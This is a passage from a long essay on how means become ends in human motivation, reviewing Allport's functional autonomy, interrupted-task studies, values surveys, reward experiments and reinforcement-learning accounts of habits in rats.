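McDougall had already made a good objection to Woodworth's version of the theory. If a means can become a motive through use, the skills people use most should become the strongest motives. Adults are well practised at walking, speaking and dressing, yet they usually do these things for some other purpose.

Allport accepted that this was a problem and changed the theory. He now argued that a skill drives people only while they are still perfecting it. A small child walks and talks for the sake of it, and a learner driver is eager to master the car, but once the skill is automatic it becomes a tool. Some interests last because nobody ever completes them, as with a scholar who always has unsolved problems or a craftsman who can always improve.

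This fits the workman well, and perhaps the miser too, since no sum of money is ever the final one. It doesn't fit all of Allport's other examples. The ex-sailor may have been fully competent for decades. Allport also says that smokers crave the ritual as well as the nicotine, though smoking is easy to master. Dewey had pointed out in *Human Nature and Conduct* that habits such as gambling and drinking obviously have a pull of their own, while people think of walking and typing as passive tools. Having more to learn doesn't explain the difference between a gambler and a typist. Allport admitted in a footnote that some people seem to like walking, or talking for the sake of talking. His reply therefore explains why many means never become ends, but a motive can last even when nothing is left to master or finish.

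### Unfinished tasks, ninety years later

Allport's reply relied partly on experiments with interrupted tasks. Bluma Zeigarnik and Maria Ovsiankina had tested the psychologist Kurt Lewin's idea that forming an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person carries it out. They gave people a series of short tasks and stopped them partway through some. In 1927 Zeigarnik reported that people remembered the interrupted tasks much better than the finished ones, and in 1928 Ovsiankina reported that people tended to go back to interrupted tasks without being asked. Allport concluded that finishing a task had become a need in itself, one that did not depend on rivalry or any more basic drive.

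*Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) combined the results of 59 publications on the two effects. Zeigarnik's participants had recalled 1.9 interrupted tasks for every finished one, but she averaged each person's ratio, so a few extreme people could raise the result. Averaging the numbers of tasks before taking the ratio gives 1.61 for her data and 0.99, or practically no difference, across 38 publications. Eight publications, including Zeigarnik's, contained enough detail to calculate a standardised effect, which was small (0.15 standard deviations in favour of interrupted tasks).

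The evidence for an urge to resume interrupted tasks is stronger. Across 21 publications, people resumed them 67% of the time on average, although individual studies ranged from 36% to 100%. Ghibellini and Meier compare the average with a chance rate of 50%. A better comparison would be how often people pick up a puzzle they have never started, and there is no reason to expect that rate to be 50%. In one study, even some patients with severe amnesia resumed a puzzle they could not remember, but they had twenty minutes to wait and may have been bored.

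So Allport was probably right that people stay somewhat inclined to resume an unfinished task, and wrong to treat memory as evidence of it. But this inclination is weak evidence about motives that last for decades, because someone who returns to a jigsaw after an hour still has their original reason for doing it. In another experiment that Ghibellini and Meier describe, people kept working on puzzles after completing them, which also suggests that the urge to finish differs from interest in the activity. A pianist who still loves to play a piece after mastering it is more like those people than like someone with an unfinished task.

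### What else could keep the miser saving

Suppose the miser became thrifty because he was poor, and he is no longer poor. He may now want money for its own sake. Or he may still fear poverty and find that a full strongbox calms him every evening, in which case his money now serves a different purpose. He may also save from habit, or because money still feels as important as it did when he was poor and he has never reconsidered. An observer would see the same hoarding in each case, just as the coastal train ride and the concert had the same value for different reasons.

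A currency change could help separate these explanations. If the miser learned that his banknotes would soon be worthless and rushed to exchange them for new ones, he probably didn't love those particular notes, though he might still love being rich, either for itself or for the feeling of safety. If he kept the old notes and went on counting them after they could buy nothing, habit or a real attachment would be more likely. Allport reports no such test. He sensibly argued that psychologists should study a motive as it is now, not as it began, but many of his own examples show more about how a motive began than about what keeps it going.

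The mother's loyalty to her son is harder to explain as a means to something else. A critic could say that she stands by him to avoid guilt, but she would probably feel much less guilt about leaving him if she didn't already care about him. The guilt therefore doesn't replace care as an explanation. The miser's attachment to money is easier to explain as a means, because a man can want the safety that money brings without caring about money itself.

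### Rokeach's two lists and Schwartz's maps

Surveys can cover far more people than Allport's examples. In the best-known one, the American psychologist Milton Rokeach asked people to rank 18 "terminal" and 18 "instrumental" values by importance. Sociotype's *History of the Schwartz Values Theory* gives freedom, happiness and equality as examples of terminal values, and honesty, ambition and responsibility as instrumental ones.

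Rokeach, though, defined the two kinds of value differently from the philosophers. His terminal values are states of life or of the world that people would like to reach, and his instrumental values are ways of behaving. Honesty is therefore on his instrumental list, even for a woman who cares about it for its own sake and so holds it as a terminal value in the sense used so far. Freedom is on his terminal list, even for a merchant who wants it only because it is good for trade. Rokeach recognised that people can treat any of his terminal values as a means to another.

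The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz at first expected Rokeach's division to matter. He and Wolfgang Bilsky included it in their theory in *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values* (1987). In *Toward a theory of the universal content and structure of values* (1990), they reported that it distinguished people's values in every sample they had studied, from countries including Australia, Finland and Hong Kong, but Schwartz changed his mind after a much larger study.

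*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values* (Schwartz, 1994) reports answers from 25,863 people in 44 countries, mostly schoolteachers and university students. They rated 56 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The first 30 were phrased as nouns, like Rokeach's terminal values, and the other 26 as adjectives, like his instrumental values. Schwartz then mapped the values for each of 97 samples, placing two values close together if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. If people treated Rokeach's two kinds of value differently, the nouns and adjectives should have appeared in different areas of the maps.

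The maps showed no sign of Rokeach's division between terminal and instrumental values, although the method could detect other divisions clearly. In 96 of the 97 samples, values such as creativity and an exciting life lay opposite values such as obedience and social order. In 94 samples, values concerned with other people's welfare lay opposite those concerned with personal success and power.

Schwartz suspected that the earlier result came from the layout of the questionnaire. People who rate two separate lists may use the scale a little differently on each, which makes the items on a list look related. In the new survey he had people pick and rate their most and least important values on each list before rating the rest, so that they would use the scale the same way on both. He also reports a test by Weishut (1989), who asked 166 Israeli teachers to rate 89 values, 16 of which appeared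 both as a noun and as an adjective. The teachers gave both forms nearly the same ratings. If changing "honest" to "honesty" is enough to move a value from one list to the other and hardly changes the answers, the lists probably differ mainly in grammar. Schwartz dropped the distinction from his definition of values and called them goals.

This is strong evidence against Rokeach's division, but it is little help in judging whether people separate ends from means, because nobody asked them why they valued anything. Someone who rates wealth at 6 may want it for itself, for security or to impress a neighbour. Schwartz's maps could not have shown which, because he drew them from correlations. Correlations are symmetric, so they can't distinguish wanting wealth for the sake of security from wanting security for the sake of wealth. Wealth appeared among the power values in 95% of the samples, so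 people who prize wealth tend to prize the other power values too, but they may want wealth to get power, power to get wealth, or both for some other reason.

### Why cadets came to West Point

A questionnaire about reasons addresses the question more directly. Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) used one in *Multiple Types Of Motives Don't Multiply The Motivation Of West Point Cadets* to study more than 10,000 cadets at the United States Army's officer academy. (This is Barry Schwartz, not the author of the values survey.) According to Pacific Standard's *Looking for a Promotion*, the cadets belonged to the classes of 1997 to 2006, except for 2003, which had answered different questions.

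At the start of their first year, the cadets indicated how far each of 31 reasons, spread across two questionnaires, explained their decision to come (details quoted in Bownds 2014, *Motivation not improved by multiple motives*). They could endorse as many reasons as they liked. The researchers used a statistical method to group reasons that cadets answered alike, and focused on two kinds. They counted wanting to be an Army officer as an internal motive and wanting later benefits of attending, such as a good job, as an instrumental one. They then followed the cadets' careers to see who became an officer, who stayed beyond the compulsory five years, and whom the Army considered for early promotion.

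Cadets with stronger internal motives did better on all three measures, but their advantage was smaller if they also had strong instrumental motives. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mixed Motives May Mess Up Motivation* reports that cadets with strong motives of both kinds were less likely to graduate, and that those who became officers were less likely to stay past five years. *Do you love what you do* (2014), a post on the law-firm consultant's blog Adam Smith, Esq., interprets a graph of cadets' chances of becoming officers as showing that internal motivation made no reliable difference among those with strong instrumental motives.

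If motives simply added together, a cadet who wants to be an officer for its own sake and also expects it to help his later career should be at least as keen as a cadet who has only the first motive. Wrzesniewski and colleagues conclude instead that the instrumental motives weakened the internal ones. That may be right, but they observed the motives and did not assign them. Cadets who arrived thinking about good jobs may also have considered civilian careers more closely, or have differed in other ways that made them more likely to leave.

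The study also divided reasons in an unusual way. The researchers acknowledged that no item described a "pure" internal motive, that is, valuing being a cadet as an end in itself. They counted wanting to be an officer as internal because it means wanting to do what officers do. Strictly speaking, someone who attends West Point to become an officer is treating attendance as a means. They may want to be an officer for its own sake, or because their father was one and would be disappointed otherwise, and both count as internal on the questionnaire. The scale therefore measures how closely a reason is connected with a soldier's work, and only roughly whether the cadet wants that work for itself.

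For Allport's theory, the most interesting cadets would be those who came for the career benefits and grew to love the Army. Some of those who came for a good job and stayed for twenty years may have been examples of functional autonomy, but the study can't identify them because it measured motives only on arrival. A discussion on an Athabasca University site quotes the researchers' remark that their design could not take account of changes in motivation in the years after entry.

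Other studies suggest that mixed motives are not always a handicap. Fishbach and Woolley's *The structure of intrinsic motivation* describes a study in which paid firefighters who both enjoyed the work and wanted to help people signed up for more overtime than those with only one of these motives. Paid fundraisers with both motives likewise made more calls and raised more donations. These results may differ from the West Point result because wanting to help people is closer to a firefighter's work than wanting a good job is to a cadet's. Woodruff (2017) also concluded that soldiers' self-interested reasons for enlisting, including extrinsic ones, can benefit the military if they fit its interests. *The psychological pathways to maritime English motivation* (2026) found that pressure from certification exams did no detectable harm to Chinese maritime cadets' learning of English, while motivation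 from shame did a little. The maritime study measured learning, not years of service, so it does not contradict the West Point result, but it makes a general rule against mixed motives unlikely.

### What people can report about their own ends

More recent questionnaires often ask about several motives for a single activity, and people regularly report both intrinsic and extrinsic ones. *University Students' Motives-for-Physical-Activity Profiles* describes earlier surveys that sorted people who exercise into three groups. The first scored above average on every motive, from enjoyment to appearance. The second scored about average on fitness and appearance and low on intrinsic motives. The third scored high on enjoyment and company and low on extrinsic motives. These scores are relative to other respondents, so a person in the first group may just agree strongly with everything. Still, a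 survey that made people choose between exercising for fun and for their health would misdescribe many of them.

*Human and nonhuman norms* (2024) argues that motives for following social norms also "defy a simple two-way distinction", because they range from immediate rewards, through more distant rewards that depend on other people, to rewards that come from within. It adds that a person may follow a norm both from self-interest and for its own sake, which makes following it another mixed value.

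A more serious difficulty is that researchers usually measure a proxy for what they want to know. Fishbach and Woolley explain that they commonly ask people how interesting or enjoyable an activity is, and take positive answers as a sign that people do it for its own sake. Enjoyment is good evidence of that for a hobby, but poor evidence for Allport's mother, who gets little pleasure from her son and still wants him to be all right. It can also mislead in the other direction, because a person may play a card game only for the pleasure, in which case the pleasure is the end and the game is a means to it.

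One could instead ask people the removal question, such as whether they would still go running if it did nothing for their health or looks. Many could answer sincerely, and the West Point results suggest that stated reasons are informative, since they predicted what cadets did years later. But a stated reason can predict behaviour without identifying what someone values for its own sake. A woman who says she would keep running may not have noticed that she also runs to see her friends.

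The miser would find the question harder because his coins have always been useful. He might say yes because the coins he pictures still look like wealth. Or he might say no because the question sounds foolish, and then find he can't throw them away.

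## Controlled experiments: how a means comes to feel like an end

Experimenters can run the removal test with a reward they control, though they can't make a miser's coins useless. They reward people for an activity, then withdraw the reward. In a common version, the free-choice test, the experimenter announces that the session is over and then records whether people continue the activity. People don't have to guess at their own feelings because the experimenter observes their behavior.

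But the test removes only the benefit the experimenter added. People who continue a task unpaid may enjoy it, but they may also want to look diligent or to finish. Fishbach and Woolley have used the test with people who could finish a story or find the last difference in a spot-the-difference exercise. Some may have felt only the urge to complete an unfinished task, which Allport had also relied on. Many other experiments just ask people how much they enjoyed themselves, which is even weaker evidence.

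### Joining an activity to its goal

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) set out the theory behind many of the recent experiments in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*. They hold that an activity feels like an end in itself to the degree that a person's mind joins it to the goal it serves, and they call this means-ends fusion. For example, someone strolling in a park would find it odd to be asked what the stroll was for, while someone crossing the same park to get to work could answer at once.

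According to the theory, an activity can fuse with a goal for four reasons. The two may have occurred together many times. Each may be linked only to the other, with no other goal for the activity and no other activity that serves the goal. They may be similar, as a training course is similar to the goal of improving but not to the goal of relaxing. Or the activity may achieve the goal quickly. Fusion has two effects. People see the activity as a good way of reaching the goal and put more effort into it, and the feelings associated with the goal spread to the activity, so that someone working towards an exciting reward is excited while working.

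Kruglanski and colleagues treat being an end as a matter of degree, because a mind can join an activity and its goal more or less closely. An employee who happily takes a report home is more absorbed in her work than one who is waiting for five o'clock, but she also wants her salary. In fusion theory, the degree depends on how hard the person finds it to separate the activity from its goal. This differs from a mixed value like the coastal train ride, which was partly an end because it had a reward of its own. Fishbach and Woolley describe an employee so immersed in pursuing a bonus that the work probably feels like an end in itself. If the firm cancelled the bonus, he might well go home, in which case the work would have been a means by the removal test, however it felt.

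The theory also differs from the older self-determination theory of Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. They hold that people are born with needs for autonomy, competence and relationships, and that activities which meet these needs are the most likely to feel like ends. Fishbach and Woolley reply that a traveller who gets vaccinated before a trip abroad serves her curiosity but does not enjoy the injection. But a gambler can be enthralled by the pursuit of money, which psychologists often treat as the typical external reward. If Fishbach and Woolley are right, there is no fixed list of things that can come to feel like ends, although some activities are much easier to connect to their goals than others.

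### Paying people sooner

Woolley and Fishbach tested the effect of quick rewards in *It's about time* (2018). In one experiment, people read a book excerpt, expecting a bonus either immediately or in a month. Those who expected the money immediately enjoyed the excerpt more, found it more interesting and were more inclined to keep reading in their free time. In another experiment, the researchers asked some viewers of a late-night news show to think about what they were learning as they watched, and others to think about what they could discuss later. The first group was more intrinsically motivated to watch.

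Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?*, designed three studies to rule out the possibility that the readers had mistaken pleasure about the money for pleasure in the book. The first repeated the experiment with 87 students at a Chinese university, who read extracts from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. All the students received a basic payment. A third also expected 5 yuan straight after the experiment, a third expected it three days later, and the rest expected nothing extra. On a seven-point scale made up mostly of questions about enjoyment, the groups averaged 5.15, 4.41 and 3.77.

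In the next study, 58 students came back after three days for a second reading. Half had already received their extra 5 yuan and knew that no more was coming, and the other half were about to receive theirs. The students who had already been paid enjoyed the second reading more, by 5.18 to 4.41, though they should have enjoyed it less if the pleasure came from the prospect of money. With only 29 people in each group, the difference was barely statistically significant, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost zero to one and a half points.

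This comes close to the removal test, but it fits poorly with fusion theory. At the second reading, the students who hadn't yet been paid were about to be, and fusion theory predicts that an immediate reward makes an activity feel more like an end. The students probably kept the opinion of the readings they had formed in the first session. An impression that lasts three days is more than a passing good mood, but it is still only reported enjoyment, and students who liked Marcus Aurelius more than they expected may not choose to read him again.

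People also care less about a sum the longer they have to wait for it, so an immediate bonus might work just like a larger one. In the notation of reward and value, the reading would then lead to a more valuable next state while its own reward stayed the same. Liu and colleagues varied the size and timing of the bonus separately in their third study and found that timing had its own effect. This makes it more likely that the experience of reading changed.

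### Rewarding effort

Fishbach and Woolley illustrate repeated pairing with pigeons that peck for food. The birds become visibly excited while they peck, and seem to value pecking as an end in itself. But the food is still coming, so they may be excited about that. The same doubt applies to a tile game that people found more engrossing when clicking was more strongly associated with getting a bonus. To show that the activity has become rewarding in itself, the experimenter has to stop the reward.

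*Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022), by Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, tested whether people rewarded for mental effort would later choose it without a reward. Most theories hold that people avoid such effort when they can. In the laboratory, 121 people worked on a memory task while the researchers used cardiovascular measurements to estimate how hard they were trying. For some people the reward depended on this effort, and for others it did not. Everyone then chose how difficult a set of mathematics problems should be, knowing that they would earn nothing for solving them. Those who had been rewarded for effort chose harder problems than the others did. Five online experiments with a total of 1,457 people also supported the conclusion that rewarding effort makes people more willing to choose it unrewarded.

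These people passed the removal test more convincingly than the readers did, because they turned down easier problems when they had nothing to gain, and on a different task from the one that had been rewarded. They may still not have wanted effort for its own sake. They might have formed a habit of choosing the demanding option, or concluded that the experimenters approved of effort. *An experimental manipulation of the value of effort* (Lin, Westbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports weaker results. It found only limited evidence that people rewarded for choosing harder tasks kept choosing them once the rewards stopped, and mixed evidence that the preference carried over to an unrelated task. A short period of rewards can probably make some people more willing to exert themselves, but it is unlikely to produce Allport's workman, who insists on good work at his own expense.

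### When a reward makes an end look like a means

The classic evidence about unique links concerns the opposite change, in which people lose interest in something they already enjoyed. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) picked 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw for a "Good Player Award" with a gold star and a red ribbon, some received the award as a surprise after drawing, and the rest drew and received nothing. A week or two later, the pens were back in the classroom and no award was on offer. The children who had drawn for the award spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received the surprise award.

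Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, and they explain it in at least three ways. The children may have inferred from their own behaviour that they drew for prizes and didn't much like drawing. They may have felt that the award was controlling them, as Deci and Ryan's theory predicts. Or, according to fusion theory, the award gave drawing a second goal and so weakened its link with the first, self-expression.

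Fishbach and Woolley support the last explanation with a 1995 study by Higgins and colleagues, in which children were highly engaged by a booklet that combined reading and colouring. When the researchers took either activity away, the children were less interested in the one that remained. Neither activity was a prize, so external control does not easily explain the result. But the children may just have been disappointed to get half of what they had before.

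Fishbach and Woolley also describe a college cafeteria where diners ate almost 30% less of a dish labelled "Healthy Choice Turnips" than of "Herb 'n' Honey Balsamic Glazed Turnips". They think that mentioning health weakened the link between eating and good taste. A simpler explanation is that the second dish sounds nicer.

The drawing experiment also shows a limit of the removal test. Someone who first met the children after the award would have thought drawing mattered less to them than someone who met them a few weeks earlier would have. The award had either weakened their desire to draw for its own sake or misled them about how strong that desire was. Either way, the result depends on past rewards, so a person who fails the test now may have passed it before.

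### How long the loss of interest lasts

The evidence is narrower than the general rule that popular writers made of this finding. According to Chicago Booth Review, a guest on *The Oprah Winfrey Show* told viewers in 1996 that rewarding people for an activity tends to reduce their interest in it. But in a large 1999 meta-analysis by Deci, Koestner and Ryan, neither praise nor unexpected material rewards had a negative effect on children's later motivation.

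The effect of a reward also depends on the setting. According to Fishbach and Woolley, rewards rarely reduce employees' interest, because people expect to be paid for work. In one study, a small payment made people less interested in a task that the researchers had described as a favour. It had no such effect when they described the same task as additional work, or when the payment was larger. This fits the theory's claim about similarity, since money is more similar to the purpose of a job than to that of a favour. Apart from this study, similarity has the least direct support of the four causes. Fishbach and Woolley cite a study in which CDs motivated people to evaluate songs and DVDs motivated them to evaluate films, but a person can prefer a matching prize without coming to like the task.

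Most earlier experiments measured people's interest only once, soon after the reward ended. Goswami (2016) tracked it over a series of choices in *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement*, a dissertation that led to a 2017 article with Oleg Urminsky. Online workers chose 30 times between a mathematics puzzle and an entertaining television advert, each lasting up to 30 seconds. The first eight choices carried no bonus. During the next ten, the reward group could earn 5 cents for each correct answer, and the last twelve again had no bonus.

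In the first study, which had 77 participants, the reward group chose the puzzle 88% of the time while the bonus lasted, compared with 61% for the control group. On the first choice after it ended, the reward group's share dropped to 53%, against 72% for the controls. Over all twelve unpaid choices, the two groups were nearly equal, at 66% and 65%, but an experimenter who had stopped after the first would have concluded that the bonus had damaged the reward group's interest. Goswami then combined ten studies with 1,098 participants and found the same brief drop. Afterwards the reward group chose the puzzle slightly more often than before the bonus, and at the end they rated the task slightly more interesting than the control group did (5.97 against 5.59).

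Goswami attributes the drop to people feeling entitled to a break after working hard. The drop was smaller when the puzzles were easier, as you'd expect if people were resting. It was also smaller when the bonus was larger. Theories in which rewards undermine interest usually predict the opposite, since a larger bonus should feel more controlling and give people a stronger reason to think they did the puzzles for the money.

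This is good evidence that paying adults for a mildly interesting task does no lasting harm, though it covers only the next few minutes. It doesn't explain the drawing experiment, because needing a break wouldn't make children avoid felt-tip pens a week or two after winning a ribbon. Both results may well be right, because the online workers had come to earn money while the children had been drawing for fun, so the reward changed what the activity meant to the children much more.

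The workers' steady interest in the puzzles does not show that they valued the puzzles as ends, either. Goswami had told them that the puzzles would train their reasoning and that the results would help calibrate a test. Some may have wanted to improve their reasoning or to be helpful, and they still had those reasons after the bonus ended.

### Working for points

Unlike drawing and puzzles, money does not interest people for its own sake at first. Experimenters can reproduce this with newly invented tokens. *Medium maximization* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2003) defines a "medium" as a token that people receive as the immediate reward for effort, and whose only value is that they can trade it for something else.

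*Medium maximization*, a summary on the academic paper wiki AcaWiki, describes the best-known experiment. Students could work for six minutes and receive a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or for seven minutes and receive a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task, unsurprisingly, since most people prefer vanilla. Other students could earn 60 points in six minutes or 100 points in seven. They knew that 50 to 99 points would buy the vanilla and 100 points would buy the pistachio. The work and the ice cream were the same as before, but more than half chose the longer task and got pistachio.

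Hsee and colleagues say that the points created an "illusion of advantage". One hundred is more than 60, and students who compared the points didn't consider which ice cream they would buy. In the notation used earlier, the points have a reward of zero, and their value should come entirely from what they buy. The students behaved as if they had ended the calculation one step too soon, like the chess program that stops looking ahead.

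It doesn't follow that the students had come to want points for their own sake. They presumably wouldn't have worked for points they couldn't exchange for anything, so the points would fail the removal test. Some may not even have made a mistake, since a student with no strong preference might reasonably have guessed that a flavour requiring 100 points was better than one requiring 50.

A later experiment suggests that thinking about what a means is for can correct such errors. Spiller and Ariely (2020), in *How does the perceived value of a medium of exchange depend on...*, studied how over 2,000 people valued media of exchange such as gift cards. A card that works in two shops is worth at least as much as one that works only in the better shop, because the owner can ignore the other shop. Yet people valued the more flexible card less when the second shop was much less attractive, apparently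 because they averaged the possible uses. If someone values the best use at $10 and the other at $2, averaging gives $6. But people who first stated their preferences among the uses showed no sign of undervaluing the card. The students had also judged a means carelessly, though this experiment tested the correction only on the card users.

### Chocolates that nobody could take home

The students could all eat the ice cream they had earned, but in a later series of experiments, people kept earning more than they could use. *Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) reports these experiments, which tested whether people give up leisure to earn more than they need. This is hard to judge in ordinary life, where someone with a large bank balance may be saving for retirement, emergencies or their children. The researchers therefore designed a task in which none of these reasons applied.

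Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013) describes the procedure. Each participant sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with a short, unpleasant noise like wood being sawn. "High earners" got one chocolate for every 20 noises, and "low earners" got one for every 120. In a second phase, participants could eat as many of their chocolates as they liked, but they knew from the start that they could not take any with them.

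High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. Low earners earned only 2.5. These averages imply that high earners listened to about 214 noises and low earners to about 300, so the two groups' workloads differed far less than their earning rates, which differed sixfold. High earners needed to listen to only 86 noises to earn the chocolates they ate. Hsee and colleagues call this mindless accumulation, meaning that people work until they are tired instead of until they have enough.

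Other explanations are possible. People may not have known how many chocolates they would want and have earned extra to be safe, though earning more than twice as many as they ate seems very cautious. They may have found sitting still dull and pressed the button for something to do. Or they may have liked watching the total grow, in which case accumulating was briefly an end for them, as it may be for Mill's lover of money.

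Another experiment tested some of these possibilities by limiting earnings. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that people could now earn a chocolate for every 10 noises they listened to. When they reached 12 chocolates, some learned that they could keep listening but would earn no more, while others learned that they could keep earning. Those with a limit listened to fewer noises and rated themselves as happier.

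This is a removal test of the work itself. Once the noise no longer brought chocolate, people chose more music, so they had not come to like the noise and were not pressing the button merely out of habit or boredom. The test is weaker evidence about accumulating, because the limit made further accumulation impossible. A collector would also stop buying stamps if nobody sold them. The happiness ratings suggest that adding to a useless pile gave people little pleasure, but people can want something that doesn't make them happier, as the mother who stands by her criminal son does.

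### What a moment's thought changed

The researchers then tried asking people to think. They replaced the chocolates with jokes because they could not reasonably force people to eat, and participants had to read all the jokes they had earned within three minutes. Anyone who earned too many would see each joke disappear before they could enjoy it. Extra jokes therefore made the experience worse, so it no longer made sense to earn a few more to be safe. The ideal number of jokes averaged 6.6.

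People who started straight away earned 11.3 jokes. Those whom the researchers first asked how many jokes they wanted earned 6.9 and were significantly happier at the end. The question gave them no new information about the jokes or the procedure. Thinking about the purpose of their work before they began was enough to remove most of the excess.

A pure error should disappear like this. If people had wanted a large number of jokes for its own sake, the question would have given them no reason to want fewer, and some might have named a large number and earned it. Instead they named, or at least acted on, a number that suited their enjoyment. The question may have worked by giving people a target, and they might have stuck to any number they named. That may explain why they stopped, but not why they stopped so close to the ideal, unless they had thought about enjoying the jokes when they chose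 the target.

The experiment therefore gives direct evidence that brief reflection can lead people to treat a means as a means again. But this was an easy case, because the participants had been earning jokes for only minutes, had no pride or affection invested in the total, and would find out almost immediately what it was good for. Hsee said he was not claiming that the results apply directly to real life. A banker deciding how much money he wants faces a much harder question, because he can always imagine another use for it. And if he has come to love being rich, reflecting on what money buys may not change that.

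Woolley and Fishbach also tested the effect of directing people's attention. In one experiment, people chose between two identical bags of baby carrots and ate from the one they chose. Those asked to choose the tastier-looking bag ate almost 50% more carrots than those asked to choose the healthier-looking or the more orange one. The same approach made no difference with plain spinach leaves, which most people did not find tasty. Directing people's attention can evidently bring out a pleasure that is already there, but it can't create one. Two people with the same tastes could therefore appear to value carrots differently because they were asked different questions.

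People can also be wrong about which way a reward will change their feelings. Fishbach and Woolley describe online workers who expected to enjoy their next task less when they heard it would pay more, apparently because they took the higher pay as a sign that it was unpleasant. When they did the task, they enjoyed it more than people who were not offered the increase. The workers were sincere but mistaken about how the money would affect their enjoyment, and people who carry out the removal test in their heads have to make much the same kind of prediction.

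The prompt about jokes worked on a means that was failing to serve its purpose. By contrast, the students who enjoyed Marcus Aurelius more because they were paid 5 yuan immediately, and the people who chose harder mathematics after their effort had been rewarded, had acquired a liking that did them no obvious harm. If a researcher explained where the liking came from, they might discard it as an accident or decide to keep it. Asking them how much they needed would not settle the matter, since needing something is a reason for wanting it as a means.

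## Studies of learning: how stored values outlast their reasons

Hsee's participants earned fewer jokes once they had thought about how many they wanted. Such thinking takes time, and people act without it for most of the day. One explanation from research on learning is that a brain can store an estimate of how good an action is, called a cached value, and rely on it later without working out the consequences again. If the consequences have changed in the meantime, the person may keep pursuing a means that no longer serves any purpose.

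### How value moves back from the food to the light

Suppose a light comes on, a hungry rat presses a lever, and food arrives. The food has a reward of 10, while the light and the press have no reward of their own. The rat starts with no expectations, so all three stored values are zero.

Temporal-difference learning is the standard model of how these values change. At each step, the learner compares the stored value of a state with the reward of that state plus the stored value of the next one. The gap between them is the prediction error, and the learner closes part of it:

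new V(state) = old V(state) + learning rate × [R(state) + V(next state) − old V(state)]

With a learning rate of 0.5, the first meal produces an error of 10 and raises the food's value to 5. The press gains no value yet, because the food's stored value was still zero when the rat pressed. On the second trial, the press leads to food worth 5, so the press's value rises to 2.5. The light first gains value on the third trial.

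| After trial | Light | Press | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| Many | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The learner never looks more than one step ahead, yet the light ends up with the same value as the food. If pulling a chain then turns on the light, the pull leads to a state worth 10, and the rat will learn to pull the chain even in a session without food. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and their usual human example is money. The effect fades if the food never returns, because the light's own reward is still zero. Temporal-difference learning changes values but not rewards, so it can explain why someone pursues a means without thinking of the end, but it does not by itself turn the means into an end.

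Wolfram Schultz's recordings of neurons in monkeys in the 1990s made the model influential in neuroscience. Some neurons that release the chemical dopamine fired when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, these neurons fired at the signal instead, and their firing dipped if the juice did not arrive. The model's prediction error behaves the same way, although neuroscientists still argue about what else dopamine does.

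A planner instead stores a model of what leads to what, and calculates the value of pressing when it needs to. If the food goes bad, it can calculate at once that pressing leads to something worthless. The temporal-difference learner saves effort by caching values, but they are out of date for a while whenever the world changes, because it has to go through the sequence again to update them. On the first trial with bad food, only the food's value falls, from 10 to 5. The value of pressing falls to 7.5 on the second trial, and the light's value falls to 8.75 on the third.

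### Spoiling the food

Researchers can tell the two methods apart with outcome devaluation, the laboratory form of the removal test. They train an animal to do something for food, make the food unappealing, and see whether the animal still does it.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind freely. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but without getting any food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less.

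The control group makes this result convincing. All the rats had acquired an aversion of about the same strength, none got anything for pressing during the test, and none had ever pressed the lever and received food it disliked. The rats that pressed less must have connected two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings a certain food and that this food is now disgusting, so they were treating the press as a means to the food.

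With much more training, rats can stop making this adjustment. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) credits Dickinson's group with first showing that extensively trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Psychologists call this a habit and usually explain it as a direct link between a situation and a response. On that explanation, the sight of the lever sets off the movement without the rat having even an outdated opinion of pressing.

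Long training does not always have this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they had just drunk some. Animals also do not switch cleanly from one kind of control to the other. The lecture slides *minor action puzzle* point out that even the rats in Dickinson's work that responded to the spoiled food pressed less but did not stop. In *Actions and Habits*, Dickinson and Pérez explain such results with two systems that run in parallel and whose effects add up. One combines a desire for the outcome with a belief about what causes it, and the other produces habits.

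The effects of brain damage are further evidence for two systems. According to the review *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*, rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, keep adjusting to the food's value even after extended training. Rats with damage to the inner part form habits early. A single press can therefore be partly a means to food and partly a habit, and watching the rat before the food was spoiled would not reveal this mixture.

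### Knowing the way to an end that has changed

An experiment with a longer sequence of actions shows that planning also depends on a stored value. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session in which the sequence earned them sugar water, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. Another eight received it six hours later, when they were much less likely to associate the illness with the sugar water.

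The next day, the rats that had immediately become ill performed the second action less than the others, but the first just as often. In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately after the session, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less too.

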